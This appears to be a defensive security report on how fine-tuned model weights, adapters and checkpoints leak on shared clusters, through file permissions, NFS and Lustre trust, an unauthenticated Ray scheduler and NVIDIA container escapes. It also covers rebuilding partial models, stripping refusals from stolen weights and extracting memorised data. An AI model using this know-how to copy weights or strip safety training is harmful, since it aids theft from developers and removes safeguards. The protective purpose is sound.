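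Results on such retraining are mixed. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) kept the layers they had recovered from three image classifiers and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had, the fewer training images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. The largest network had about 11 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model.

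An attack on Llama-3-8B was much less successful. For *Taylor Unswift* (2024), researchers replaced weights in the model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) with random numbers, then trained them to imitate the original's output. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for the next token, stayed above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. The test was meant to show that a protection scheme worked, so the researchers had little reason to push the attack as far as a well-funded thief would. The scheme published the protected weights in a transformed form, and *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports using a different attack to recover the weights of a 13-billion-weight model from that form in under ten minutes.

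A fraction of the original model probably provides a head start on training rather than a working model. No one appears to have published an attempt to rebuild a large language model from the slices held on one machine, so the size of that head start is a guess.

A single machine can also accumulate parts of the model over time. After a crash, the scheduler may assign it different shards while the old ones remain on its disk. If a machine were assigned one of the eight shard positions at random eight times, it would end up with shards from 5.25 different positions on average, or about two thirds of the model. The shards would come from different training steps and would not match exactly, but the weights change slowly late in a run.

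### Filling the gaps from a public base

If a partly stolen model was fine-tuned from a public one, the thief can download substitutes for any missing parts. The incomplete weights in the Fireworks AI breach, for example, would be far more useful to an intruder if the customers had started from public models.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested how well attackers could copy partly hidden image classifiers on users' devices. Developers had proposed hiding the most sensitive part of a model in a protected area of the processor and leaving the other layers exposed. The attackers filled the hidden part with weights from the public base model, then trained the result on a limited number of the protected model's answers. With a random 20% of the layers hidden, the copies were on average 3.76 times as accurate as copies made with every layer hidden, compared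 with 4.28 times as accurate with no layers hidden. In one test with 100 classes of image, the copy reached 79% accuracy with 20% of the layers hidden, 82% with none hidden and 15% with all of them hidden.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues say that hiding some of the weights failed because fine-tuning had already spread private information through all the weights before anyone decided which ones to hide. However, the attackers could learn from the protected model's outputs, which someone who finds a shard on a disk may not have.

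Language models seem to tolerate even larger gaps in their fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each weight had moved from the base model, discarded 90% of these changes at random and multiplied the rest by ten. The fine-tuned models performed almost as well as before, and the largest, with 70 billion weights, tolerated the loss of 99%. The multiplication makes up for the discarded changes because a model adds up thousands of small effects at a time. If 1,000 changes each raise a sum by 0.001, the total effect is 1, and keeping 100 of them at ten times the size gives the same total.

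A machine with 12.5% of a fine-tuned model is missing 87.5% of the changes, less than the 90% that Yu and colleagues discarded. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because they discarded changes at random among individual weights, so every sum kept some of its changes, whereas a thief with one eighth of the rows has all the changes for some sums and none for others. Their method also stopped working on models trained for much longer on new text, where changes typically reached about 0.03, compared with within 0.002 after ordinary fine-tuning.

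A company that has fine-tuned a public model should therefore treat a leak of any sizeable piece of the weights as a possible leak of the whole fine-tuning. Keeping the name of the base model secret gives little protection. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared weights position by position and found only minor differences between Llama-3.1-8B and three models fine-tuned from it, but much larger differences between Llama and Mistral models. Anyone with a few matrices could run the same comparison against popular public models.

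The weight changes from fine-tuning can also take up less space than the full model. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 27.5% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6% in a Qwen model by more than one millionth. For the Llama model, a file with the changed values and a map of their positions would take about 5.4 GB, compared with 16 GB for the full model.

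### Adapters

An adapter is smaller still, because the developer decides before training to keep the change separate from the base model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original matrix *W* as it was and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Software usually also multiplies *BA* by a constant, which it records in a settings file. If *B* is a column with the numbers 1 and 2, and *A* is a row with 3 and 4, their product is a matrix with the rows 3, 4 and 6, 8. Storing *B* and *A* saves no space here, because four stored numbers give four changes, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

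A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so the adapter needs

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers,

or 0.8% of the matrix. If a developer adapts 64 such matrices in a model with 8 billion weights, the adapter has 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 MB in 16-bit form. The full model takes 16 GB, nearly a thousand times as much.

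When the base model is public, those 17 MB contain everything the company added through training. A thief can download *W*, add *BA* and run exactly the model that the company runs, without repairing anything or needing more computing power than the base model requires. The file is also small enough to email. A thousand customers' adapters come to 17 GB, about the size of one copy of the base model.

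Merging an adapter into a public base model does not hide it, because subtracting the public weights *W* from the merged matrix gives *BA* again, apart from rounding errors. If the base model is private, an adapter stolen without it cannot be run and is worth much less, though it may still reveal something about the training data.

### What weight differences reveal about training data

Someone with both a base model and its fine-tuned version can study what the fine-tuning changed and, most easily, learn its purpose. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on the same texts and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does. A model trained on insurance claims, for example, might favour "deductible". *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an AI agent that identified the purpose of narrow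 fine-tuning by comparing the models' internal activations. This worked even when the agent used the raw base model rather than the chat version from which the fine-tuning had started, so a thief would not need to find the exact starting model.

Adapters can also reveal how much data they were trained on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) analysed 210 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on one to six images, and found that the weights changed more in versions trained on fewer images. These results don't establish whether the pattern would distinguish 10,000 customer records from 20,000.

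Other methods estimate what the data contained. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of subjects in the fine-tuning data from the base and final weights, but the analyst needs sample texts from the source of that data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) aims to find texts that would train the base model as effectively as the real ones did. Neither aim requires recovering a customer's actual documents, so a company could lose the commercial value of its dataset even if no individual record is exposed.

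Recovering particular records usually depends on the model having memorised them. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes an attack that recovers private facts a model has seen but no longer gives when asked directly. The attack fine-tunes the model on invented examples of the same kind of question, with no real private data, and it raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points in six language models. In one comparison, adapters trained this way raised recovery from 42% to 63% on a checkpoint that had seen the facts but had no effect on a matching checkpoint that had not, so the attack was recovering memorised facts rather than teaching the model to guess.

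This attack requires the ability to train the model, which a thief with the weights has and an ordinary user of a chat service does not. A company that tests its model only by asking it questions could wrongly conclude that the private data has gone. (Researchers have also extracted one layer of commercial models through their public interfaces, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes, but that is a different route from a leaked file.)

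### Early checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually weaker than the finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on protecting training methods, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a checkpoint saved halfway through a run would be roughly eight months of algorithmic progress behind the final model. The gap may be larger, because many runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and much of the final improvement comes then. A thief with enough computing power could carry out that last stage with other data.

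An early checkpoint can nevertheless be more dangerous than the released model. Developers usually train a model to predict text first, and only afterwards to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a checkpoint from before the safety training has not learned to refuse. A leak would be worst late in development, when the model already follows instructions well but its safety training is unfinished. A checkpoint trained only to predict text is harder to use, but the lack of instruction training may not delay a thief for long, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe techniques for improving a finished base model as typically cheap.

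An early checkpoint poses only limited extra danger compared with the final weights, because a thief can also train the refusals out of the final weights. The early checkpoint saves the thief that work. It may also contain private data or dangerous technical knowledge that the developer later tried to remove, and the thief wouldn't need an attack like the one in *Sleeping Secrets* to recover it.

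For a company that publishes its models, an early checkpoint from before safety training may be the most sensitive set of weights it has. Anyone who obtained it could subtract it from the public release and see which weights the safety training had changed.

A series of checkpoints may reveal changes in the training data as well as in the settings. The method in *WARP* simulates the path from base to final model by blending the two, because the analyst lacks the real intermediate checkpoints. Someone with the whole series could in principle estimate the mixture of data for each stretch of training and see, for example, when the developer added more program code or mathematics. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this on a large commercial run, and the analyst would still need suitable sample texts. Checkpoints from abandoned experiments could also show a competitor which designs had not been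 worth pursuing.

Who would benefit depends on what leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen model is useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the resources to apply it. A criminal group would gain most from the final weights or a late checkpoint without safety training. A rival developer might prefer the series of checkpoints, even if every model in it were weaker than its own.

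## File permissions on shared clusters

On a shared cluster, the permissions on a checkpoint and on the folders above it determine which other accounts can read it. Most files keep their default permissions, which on many Linux systems let every account read them.

### Owner, group and others

For each file, Linux, the operating system on nearly all large clusters, sorts accounts into the owner, the members of one group, and all others. Each class can have permission to read, write or execute. In a listing, `-rw-r--r--` means the owner can read and write the file and everyone else can only read it. Administrators usually write permissions as one digit per class, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so this file is 644. A file is world-readable (readable by every account on the system) only if its last digit is 4 or more.

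Read permission on a directory lets an account list the names inside, and execute permission lets it reach the contents. To open a file, an account needs execute permission on every directory along the path and read permission on the file.

A program normally requests permissions of 666 when it creates a file and 777 when it creates a directory. The umask, a setting that each session inherits, removes permissions from that request. According to NERSC's *Unix File Permissions*, a guide from an American supercomputing centre, the calculation works bit by bit. With a umask of 027, the 2 removes the group's write permission and the 7 removes all permissions from others, so 666 becomes 640.

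| umask | New files | New directories | Who can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | 664 | 775 | Every account |
| 022 | 644 | 755 | Every account |
| 027 | 640 | 750 | Owner and group |
| 007 | 660 | 770 | Owner and group, and both can write |
| 077 | 600 | 700 | Owner |

Some guides, such as Oakland University's *Changing Default Permissions*, teach plain subtraction instead. This always works for directories but can fail for files. For example, 666 − 027 is 637 in base 8, which would let every account outside the group read and write the file.

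Computing centres set different default umasks. The University of California, Riverside, used 022 until 19 February 2026 and then switched to 027. UCR HPCC's *File Permission Advice* describes the old setting as the default on most Linux systems. The Belgian supercomputer Lucia uses 002, according to Cenaero's *Umask*, so any user can read new files there and the whole group can change them. William & Mary, an American university, has used 077. Virginia Tech moved from 022 to 007 in August 2025. Virginia Tech ARC's *ARC System Changes* (2025) gives easier collaboration within projects as the reason, but the change also closed new files to users outside the group.

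A new default umask does not change the permissions on existing files. Virginia Tech told its users to change those themselves, and both Virginia Tech and Riverside explain how to restore the old umask with one line in a login script. A centre that tightened its default last year may still hold years of checkpoints that other users can read, and some users may still be creating more.

### One run with default settings

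Suppose Mara fine-tunes a model on a cluster with a umask of 022. Her job writes to her folder on scratch, a large, fast storage area for the files of running jobs. That folder has permissions of 755, as do the folders the job creates inside it, and the file containing the weights has permissions of 644. Other users have execute permission on every folder leading to the file and read permission on the file itself, so every account on the cluster can copy the model, although Mara never chose to share it.

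The library that writes a checkpoint can change the file's permissions. Lightrun's *Checkpoint handler save files with wrong permissions* reproduces a bug report in which a user compared PyTorch's ordinary save function with the checkpoint handler of Ignite, an add-on library. Other accounts could read the file saved by the ordinary function, but only the owner could read the one saved by Ignite's handler. The user reported the stricter permissions as the bug. A project that uses both methods could end up with a mix of private and world-readable checkpoints.

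Mara can block all of this access at once by setting her scratch folder's permissions to 700. Other accounts then can't enter the folder to reach the readable files inside it. UCR HPCC recommends restricting a parent directory because this gives the most protection for the least effort.

A folder that gives others execute but not read permission, such as mode 711, is a weaker barrier. Other users can't list its contents, but they can open any readable file whose name they know. Checkpoint names are easy to guess because they follow the step count and the library's standard file names. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, also point out that most job schedulers let users see one another's jobs by default, and a job's details can include its working directory.

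Even a fully closed parent folder protects files only from access through paths that include it. If an administrator or a container service mounts `run7` directly inside a container (an isolated environment for running a program), programs there can bypass the closed folder and read any file in `run7` with permissions of 644. A hard link, a second name for the same file in another directory, also bypasses the closed folder. A symbolic link doesn't, because it only stores the original path and Linux still checks every folder on it.

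Copying and moving files causes problems more often. Virginia Tech ARC warns that a moved file keeps its original permissions and group, so a 644 checkpoint that was safe inside a closed home folder becomes readable to others once someone moves it to an open one. Snapshots, which are read-only copies of a file system at one moment, also keep the permissions from that moment. If Mara closes her folder on Tuesday, it stays open in Monday's snapshot, and she can't change that. Setting the files to 600 as well as closing the folder guards against most of these cases, but it can't change the permissions in old snapshots.

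### Groups, shared accounts and quick fixes

With a umask of 027, a checkpoint gets permissions of 640, so everyone in its group can read it, and that group may be the whole research department. At the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center, Prout and colleagues report, each user's default group contains only that user, so the same permissions keep everyone else out. Project folders are usually open to more people. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Project Filesystem Storage Policy v1.1* gives all members of a project read and write access by default, so a colleague could also overwrite or alter a checkpoint.

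File permissions can't separate people who share an account. Teams often run training, evaluation and data preparation under one service account so that jobs keep working when an employee leaves. Every job under that account can read every checkpoint the account owns, even if the file's mode is 600. Running jobs as root is worse, because Linux exempts that administrator account from ordinary permission checks. The team in the Ignite bug report usually ran jobs as root inside its containers.

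Users also loosen permissions when a job fails with "permission denied". The quickest fix is to give everybody full access with `chmod 777`, and no later error message prompts them to undo it. NREL's *Data Security Best Practices* (2023), from an American energy laboratory, warns users against doing this to their home or scratch folders. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) describes anecdotal evidence that professional administrators also often grant too much access when they resolve such errors. *Multiview*, a paper on a tool that suggests narrower fixes, reports a user study in which 20 people worked on five real access problems. Without the tool, 44% of their fixes were insecure, compared with 2% with it. The study was small and its designers were testing their own tool, but 44% is high for people who knew that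 someone would examine their work.

Teams may also want to loosen permissions so that users can share cached models. Hugging Face's download library once stored models so that only the user who had downloaded them could read them. Lightrun's *Permission on local cached files should be configurable* reproduces a request to change this, on the grounds that separate caches waste disk space and make each user wait for a new download. The request is reasonable for public models, but if a team opens the whole cache and someone later downloads a private fine-tuned model into it, the private model becomes readable too. It is safer to keep one shared cache for public models and a separate one for each private project.

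Temporary directories such as `/tmp` have to let every account create files. Administrators protect them with the sticky bit, which lets only the owner of a file or of the directory delete the file, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The sticky bit doesn't restrict reading, so any account on that machine can read a checkpoint saved there with mode 644 for as long as the file exists.

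Restoring a file from backup can undo a permissions fix. The Ohio centre keeps up to 14 older versions of overwritten files, and keeps deleted or overwritten data for 90 days. Backup software normally restores a file's permissions along with its contents. If a team restricts access to its checkpoints in March and later restores one from a February backup, the file can return to mode 644, which is world-readable.

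### Why NFS trusts the client

File permissions work only if the machine enforcing them can be trusted, and with network storage that machine may belong to someone else. NFS, the Network File System, lets many client machines use folders on a server as if they were local. Linux identifies users by number, and under NFS's basic authentication method, AUTH_SYS, the client sends the user's number and groups with each request. The server doesn't verify them. The numbers also cross the network unencrypted, according to SmartOS's *NFSSEC(7)*.

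Suppose Mara is user 1500 and her checkpoint has permissions of 600, so only she can read or write it. Dev is root on a workstation that mounts the same storage. If his workstation sends a request as user 1500, the server treats it as Mara's, even though the file's permissions are set correctly, because it doesn't verify the user ID.

Root squashing restricts only requests from user 0, which is root. The server changes the number to that of a powerless account, normally 65534. Dev then can't read a 600 file as root, but he can still read a 644 file that he can reach. According to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for NFS server settings, squashing is on by default and leaves all other user numbers unchanged. Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns that root on a client can switch to another user and read that user's files. Root squashing therefore offers little privacy where users have root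 on their own machines, as they often do on workstations and rented virtual machines.

With Kerberos, the file server doesn't have to rely on the user ID number that the client reports. The user first proves their identity to a trusted server, which issues a ticket, a time-limited cryptographic credential that the file server uses to identify them. Red Hat's *The AUTH_GSS authentication method* lists three levels: `krb5` verifies the user, `krb5i` also detects tampering, and `krb5p` also encrypts the traffic. Root on a client can still use tickets that other people have left on that machine. If 400 people use the storage and three have tickets on Dev's workstation, he might reach those three people's files instead of everyone's.

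Red Hat notes that stronger protection slows the storage down. This matters when a run writes a 980 GB checkpoint. Tickets also expire, commonly within a day or so, so a run that lasts for months needs a way to renew them automatically. Even so, the US defence security baseline for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 requires this type of authentication for NFS, according to STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must be configured so that the Network File System (NFS)* (2026). The stated reason is that someone could set the user or group number wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

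NFS can also use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. In the stricter `mtls` mode, the server checks each client machine's certificate. This keeps out unknown machines but doesn't identify the person using a known one. An administrator has to require `mtls` for each exported folder because the default still accepts unencrypted connections.

Closed parent folders also protect files less reliably over NFS. When a server exports only part of a file system, it needs a "subtree check" to confirm that each request is for a file in that part. The check also enforces some restrictions on folders that only root can enter. It has been off by default for many years because it causes problems when users rename open files. The manual recommends exporting whole file systems instead, which means giving a sensitive project its own file system.

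A flaw that Red Hat disclosed in March 2026 further weakened the protection that parent folders provide. Red Hat says in GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-12801* (2026) that a client using version 3 of NFS could reach any subfolder of an exported folder, regardless of file permissions and root squashing. Red Hat rated the flaw moderate and issued corrected packages but offered no workaround, so administrators have to update. When the record came out, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

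### Lustre and tenant boundaries

The shared file system Lustre has a similar problem, but it also has a boundary between tenants. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) explains how Lustre servers assign each client machine by network address to a policy group, called a nodemap. The nodemap can limit a tenant to one part of the file system and translate its user numbers. With an offset of 100,000, a tenant's user 1500 becomes user 101,500 on the server, so another tenant's user 1500 can have a different number there.

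This works if ordinary users don't have root on the clients. A user with root may be able to change the client's address and so appear to belong to another tenant. In that case, Buisson recommends Kerberos or a shared secret key. With a shared key, the server finds the tenant from the address and refuses the connection if the client doesn't hold that tenant's key.

A shared key authenticates the connecting machine but not the user, as HPCwire (2016) reported when the feature was new. Someone with root access to one of a tenant's machines can therefore still pose as that tenant's other users. Buisson also described work in progress that would identify tenants by key alone, so administrators would not have to update lists of addresses. Any machine with a copy of the key would then count as the tenant's, so the key file would need as much protection as the checkpoints.

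Customers of managed services still need to check these settings. For Google Cloud's managed Lustre service, *IP-based access control* states that root squashing is off unless the customer turns it on. Google calls the feature "best effort" and tells customers to rely on firewall rules and trusted machines instead. When squashing is on, the unprivileged account that replaces root can by default read the file system but not write to it, so squashing protects against damage more than against copying.

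| Storage setting | What root on one client may still read |
|---|---|
| NFS, basic method, no root squashing | Everything in the exported folder |
| NFS, basic method, root squashing | Any ordinary user's files, by posing as that user |
| NFS with Kerberos | Files of users with tickets on that machine |
| Lustre, tenants identified by address | The tenant's files, and another tenant's if a false address works |
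| Lustre with a shared key | The tenant's files |

World-readable files come on top of this in every row, if the client can reach them.

### Auditing a project folder

An owner can find the exposed files with one search. NASA NCCS's *User Directory Permissions* gives users a command that lists files others can write to. Changing one letter makes it look for files that others can read, and a size limit leaves out small scripts:

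`find /projects/llm -xdev -type f -perm -o=r -size +10M -ls`

Here `-xdev` keeps the search on one file system and `-perm -o=r` selects files with read permission for others. A limit of 10 MB is low enough to catch a 17 MB adapter, but training settings and very small adapters need a separate search by name. Twenty checkpoints from a run with 64 processes can produce 1,280 lines for the optimizer files alone. Nearly all will have the same cause, so sorting the results by folder is quicker than checking each file.

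Each file in the results has open permissions, but whether other accounts can reach it also depends on the permissions of every folder above it. Running `namei -l` followed by the file's path prints these in order.

| File | Folders above it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `-rw-r--r--` | All `drwxr-xr-x` | Every account can read it |
| `-rw-r--r--` | One is `drwx------` | That one folder protects it |
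| `-rw-r--r--` | One is `drwx--x--x`, the rest open | Anyone who knows the path can read it |
| `-rw-r-----` | All open to the group | Every member of the group can read it |
| `-rw-r-----+` | Any | An access list may let in more people |

The search above finds only the files in the first three rows. For the others, the owner has to check the group's membership and any access lists, which name additional users or groups and what each may do. A plus sign marks a file that has an access list, and `getfacl` prints the list. On such a file, the middle three letters show the most access that any named user or group can have, so they no longer describe only the file's group.

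The search also skips folders that the person running it cannot enter. Root squashing can block even root on a client, so the folder's owner should run the search, or an administrator should run it on the storage server. A useful final test is to try opening one checkpoint from an ordinary account outside the project.

The owner should first remove other users' access to the project's top folder, which immediately stops new access through that path. The owner should then correct the permissions on the files themselves and fix the umask in the job script. If the umask isn't fixed, other users may be able to read the next save. Programs that already have a file open can keep reading it until they close it.

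A computing centre may report no problems without having checked who can read the files. UTK OIT's *Public Linux Environment World Writable Files* describes University of Tennessee scans that, like NASA's command, look for files that everyone can change. The university accepts permissions of 755 and 775, so a world-readable checkpoint would pass. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is stricter. Livermore Computing (2020) announced that it would monitor user and project folders on its shared storage and reset any that were open to everyone, for example from 755 to 750, unless the owner had a written exemption.

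### How common readable checkpoints are

No university or national computing centre appears to have published a count of world-readable checkpoints. Livermore's policy suggests that unintended sharing happened often enough to justify monitoring, but the laboratory gave no numbers.

The nearest count is old and comes from a study of file sharing. Walker (2010), in *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where the default umask was 077. Only one user had opened a directory for the group to read and write. Walker took this as evidence that computational scientists share few files while they work. It also suggests that people rarely change a default. If so, most folders at a centre with a umask of 022 would stay readable by other users, but this is a guess. Walker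 declined to draw conclusions about centres with looser settings, because permissions there don't show what users intended.

Office networks offer a rough comparison. The security company Varonis audited 80 organisations and found that 48 million of 236.5 million folders, or 20%, were open to everyone in the organisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Study finds 20 percent of sensitive files are open for any employee* (2017). Varonis sells products that fix this problem, and the audit mainly covered Windows servers, so the percentage can't be applied to research clusters. To find the figure for a cluster, an administrator would have to run the search above on it.

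### The case for open defaults

Open defaults let colleagues check a result without waiting for its author to grant access, let a new student start from an existing checkpoint, and let one copy of a large public model serve a whole department. Stricter settings also break some existing workflows, and Virginia Tech ARC told users to look for automated jobs that relied on world-readable output.

Most of this sharing is among people the owner could name, and project groups handle it well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives each project three kinds of storage area on its Lustre system, according to OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*: one private to each member (700), one shared within the project (770) and one that everybody can read (775). A researcher then shares a checkpoint by choosing where to put it. Virginia Tech ARC also recommends the setgid setting on shared folders, which gives new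 files the folder's group, so that nobody has to open a file to everyone because it was assigned the wrong group.

If one person from another laboratory needs a single checkpoint, the owner can add that person to the file's access list instead of opening the file to the whole cluster. *Sharing Data on HPC*, New York University's guide, recommends this in place of `chmod 777`. The person also needs permission to pass through the folders above the file, and the entry stays until someone removes it. Linux ignores the umask for new files in a folder that has a default access list, so a permissive list can expose new files even when the umask is strict.

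Basic NFS requests carry at most 16 groups for each user, so the server may refuse someone in 20 projects access to some of them. Having the server look up the full list of groups itself, as SmartOS does, is a better fix than opening the folder to everyone.

The Lincoln Laboratory centre gives users the least control over permissions. Prout and colleagues changed the Linux kernel so that ordinary users cannot grant any permission to "others", even with `chmod`. They can share only through approved project groups, and each group has a data steward, usually the project leader, who decides who can join and is responsible for the contents. Support staff can lift the restriction temporarily to publish software, datasets and AI models for all users. Prout and colleagues don't report how many exposures this prevented, and a modified kernel needs ongoing maintenance. A centre without the staff for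 that can get much of the benefit from a umask of 027, a private default group for every user and a regular search for readable files.

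## Leaks between jobs that share machines

File permissions protect checkpoints on shared storage, but a running job also keeps parts of the model in memory and on the local disks of the machines it uses. Other tenants may use those machines at the same time or afterward.

### What separates two tenants

Suppose Mara and Dev share a machine with eight GPUs. Mara fine-tunes a private model on four of them, and Dev runs his own software on the rest. The simplest way to separate their jobs is to run them under different user accounts. Linux then applies its usual permission checks, but both jobs still depend on the same kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces those checks.

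A container gives each job its own view of files, processes and network connections, so Dev's programs normally can't see Mara's. But the container still uses the host machine's kernel and GPU driver. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines. If Dev and Mara had separate virtual machines, Dev could take over his entire operating system without reaching Mara's, unless he also found a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware.

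Operators can also split an NVIDIA data-centre GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing units. This separates jobs more strictly than letting them take turns on a whole GPU, but it does not separate their data on disks or in main memory.

| Barrier | What it separates | What the tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Files and processes, by permission | Kernel, GPU driver, temporary folders |
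| Containers | Each job's view of files, processes and network | Kernel, GPU driver, any folder mounted in both |
| Virtual machines | Whole operating systems | Hypervisor, physical machine, any storage both can reach |
| GPU partitions | GPU memory and computing units | Everything outside the GPU |

Many services combine these barriers, for example by running each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine. None of them keeps out the operator, who controls the host. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory while programs use it, is designed to do that. These barriers also give little protection if strangers can send commands to the software that starts the jobs.

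### Schedulers that accept commands without a login

A job scheduler starts programs on a cluster's machines, so anyone who can send it commands can run code on them. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, accepts jobs through a web dashboard and a programming interface. Neither had a built-in login until November 2025, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), a post from Ray's developer, Anyscale.

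The missing login becomes dangerous when a team exposes the dashboard to other machines and a firewall allows outside traffic. A stranger can then run a job beside the team's own, normally under the same account. That job can read checkpoints restricted to the account (permissions of 600), passwords in the jobs' settings, and any shared storage the machine mounts.

Attackers have used this opening in at least two campaigns, both known as ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. Estimates of its size differ. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* puts it in the thousands, whereas Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide at the end of March 2024. Censys scans the whole internet,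 but some owners may have closed their servers after the first warnings and before its count.

Oligo's researchers reported a second campaign in November 2025. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, according to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). That total includes decoys set up by security researchers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, so it is not a count of victims.

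The attackers mainly wanted computing power for mining cryptocurrency. Once they controlled one machine, they used Ray's scheduling functions to start their software on every other machine in the cluster. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines. The attackers limited their processor use to about 60% and hid their GPU use, so Ray's dashboard could show the GPUs as idle while they were mining. An operator therefore needs measurements from outside Ray to notice such an intrusion.

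Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary model files on some of the compromised machines, and one server had mounted network storage with 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. They write that the attackers could have stolen the models, but they report no case of it. The attackers did take database passwords. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger, but the finding that model files were exposed doesn't depend on its estimate of how many servers were at risk.

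### Does Ray belong on a trusted network?

Anyscale at first disputed that Ray had a vulnerability, and VentureBeat quotes it as calling the flaw "an expected behavior and a product feature". OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the public record of the flaw, includes the company's objection that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The objection is partly right, because Ray exists to run the code people send it, and a patch that stopped it from doing so would make it useless.

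A trusted network often contains people who should not have access to one another's models. Ray's *Security* states that Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster or control what each developer may do there, and it recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. Two teams that share a cluster can therefore read each other's checkpoints if their jobs run under one account with access to both, even if no outsider can connect.

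An attacker can also get past the network boundary through a developer's laptop. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a second flaw in Ray, in a check meant to reject commands from web pages. A malicious page could bypass the check in Firefox or Safari and run commands on the machine of a developer using Ray locally. Ray fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. Nine months later, on 17 August 2026, the American agency CISA added it to its list of flaws under active attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

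After the first campaign, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside. The tool can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards traffic from an external port the tool doesn't test.

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token login, in which every request must include a long secret. Saglam called the login "opt-out" in a 2025 post, but VulnCheck lists 2.52.0 as insecure by default because users had to switch the login on. It was still optional in August 2026. Ray's documentation describes a gradual change in later versions.

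| Ray version | Token login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Not available |
| 2.52 up to 2.59 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 up to 2.61 | On by default for local clusters, with some exceptions |
| 2.61 onwards | On by default for all clusters |

One exception that matters for shared machines is a cluster started by hand without a token. In version 2.59, the user gets only a warning, and the cluster runs without a login. In 2.61, starting a cluster this way fails. Users can still turn off the login in either version, and clusters on older versions do not get the new default.

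Ray's token keeps outsiders out but doesn't isolate users from one another, because all users and machines in a cluster share it. The token never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in a file in the user's home folder. It also travels unencrypted over HTTP connections. Ray's instructions for local use are written for a machine that has one tenant or whose owner trusts everyone on it. If Mara's token file were world-readable, Dev could submit jobs to her cluster that read her checkpoints. She needs to restrict access to the file, keep the dashboard behind a firewall, and avoid sharing a cluster with anyone who shouldn't see her model.

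### Container escape through the GPU software

A job inside a container needs the host's GPU driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the two when the container starts, and parts of the toolkit run on the host as root. If the container comes from an untrusted tenant, a mistake in how the toolkit handles it can give that tenant root access to the host, which security researchers call a container escape.

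Researchers and NVIDIA have disclosed several such mistakes since 2024.

| Flaw | Cause | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Gap between a check and the use of what it checked | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A way around the repair of the 2024 flaw | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Unsafe handling of a start-up step that runs as root | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Gap between a check and the use of what it checked | 8.5 |

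The first flaw affected Nvidia's container toolkit in its default configuration, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. It let a hostile container change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. The Hacker News (2025) links this flaw to CVE-2025-23359, which again allowed a complete takeover of the host. The security company Wiz then found a different flaw in how the toolkit prepares a container, which Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces to a subtle misconfiguration.

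If Dev escaped from his container, he could read Mara's shards on the local disk and copy the memory of her running processes. He could also reach storage that the host mounts and, if the file server uses NFS's basic authentication, pose as Mara to it. In a fully sharded run on eight machines, each machine stores only an eighth of the model, but the shared folder contains complete checkpoints, so the escape would expose the whole model.

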